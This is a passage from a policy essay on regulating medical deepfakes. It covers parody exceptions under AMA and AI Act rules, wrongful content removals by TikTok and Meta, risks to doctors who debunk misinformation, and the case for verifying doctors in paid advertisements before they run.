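Rules on deepfakes should also allow parody. A comedian might use an AI-made doctor to mock miracle cures, and viewers would understand the joke. The AMA's ban on impersonation allows this because it applies only to content likely to mislead a reasonable patient. The AI Act similarly lets makers of satire disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. But a seller can add the word "parody" to a profile, so moderators should consider what viewers are likely to believe as well as the profile's wording.

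Platforms also remove legitimate content by mistake. TikTok removed about 175 million videos for all reasons in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to IT-Online. That is almost 5%, not counting mistakes that nobody challenged. Meta says in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in a quarter. Since people post hundreds of billions of items, even 0.05% would be at least 100 million mistakes. The figure doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were wrong.

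Doctors who correct misinformation are at particular risk of having their videos wrongly removed, because they often repeat the false claim before refuting it. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would help them, as would restricting a doubtful post instead of removing it while someone checks it.

The case for checking paid advertisements before they run is stronger. The platform is selling a service, and a day's delay rarely does an honest advertiser much harm. The AMA already wants advertisers to confirm that a physician has agreed to appear. If platforms had asked for proof and contacted the doctor independently, they could have stopped Perumal's advertisement before any patient saw it. A search of New Zealand's medical register would have stopped the advertisement featuring the nonexistent surgeon.
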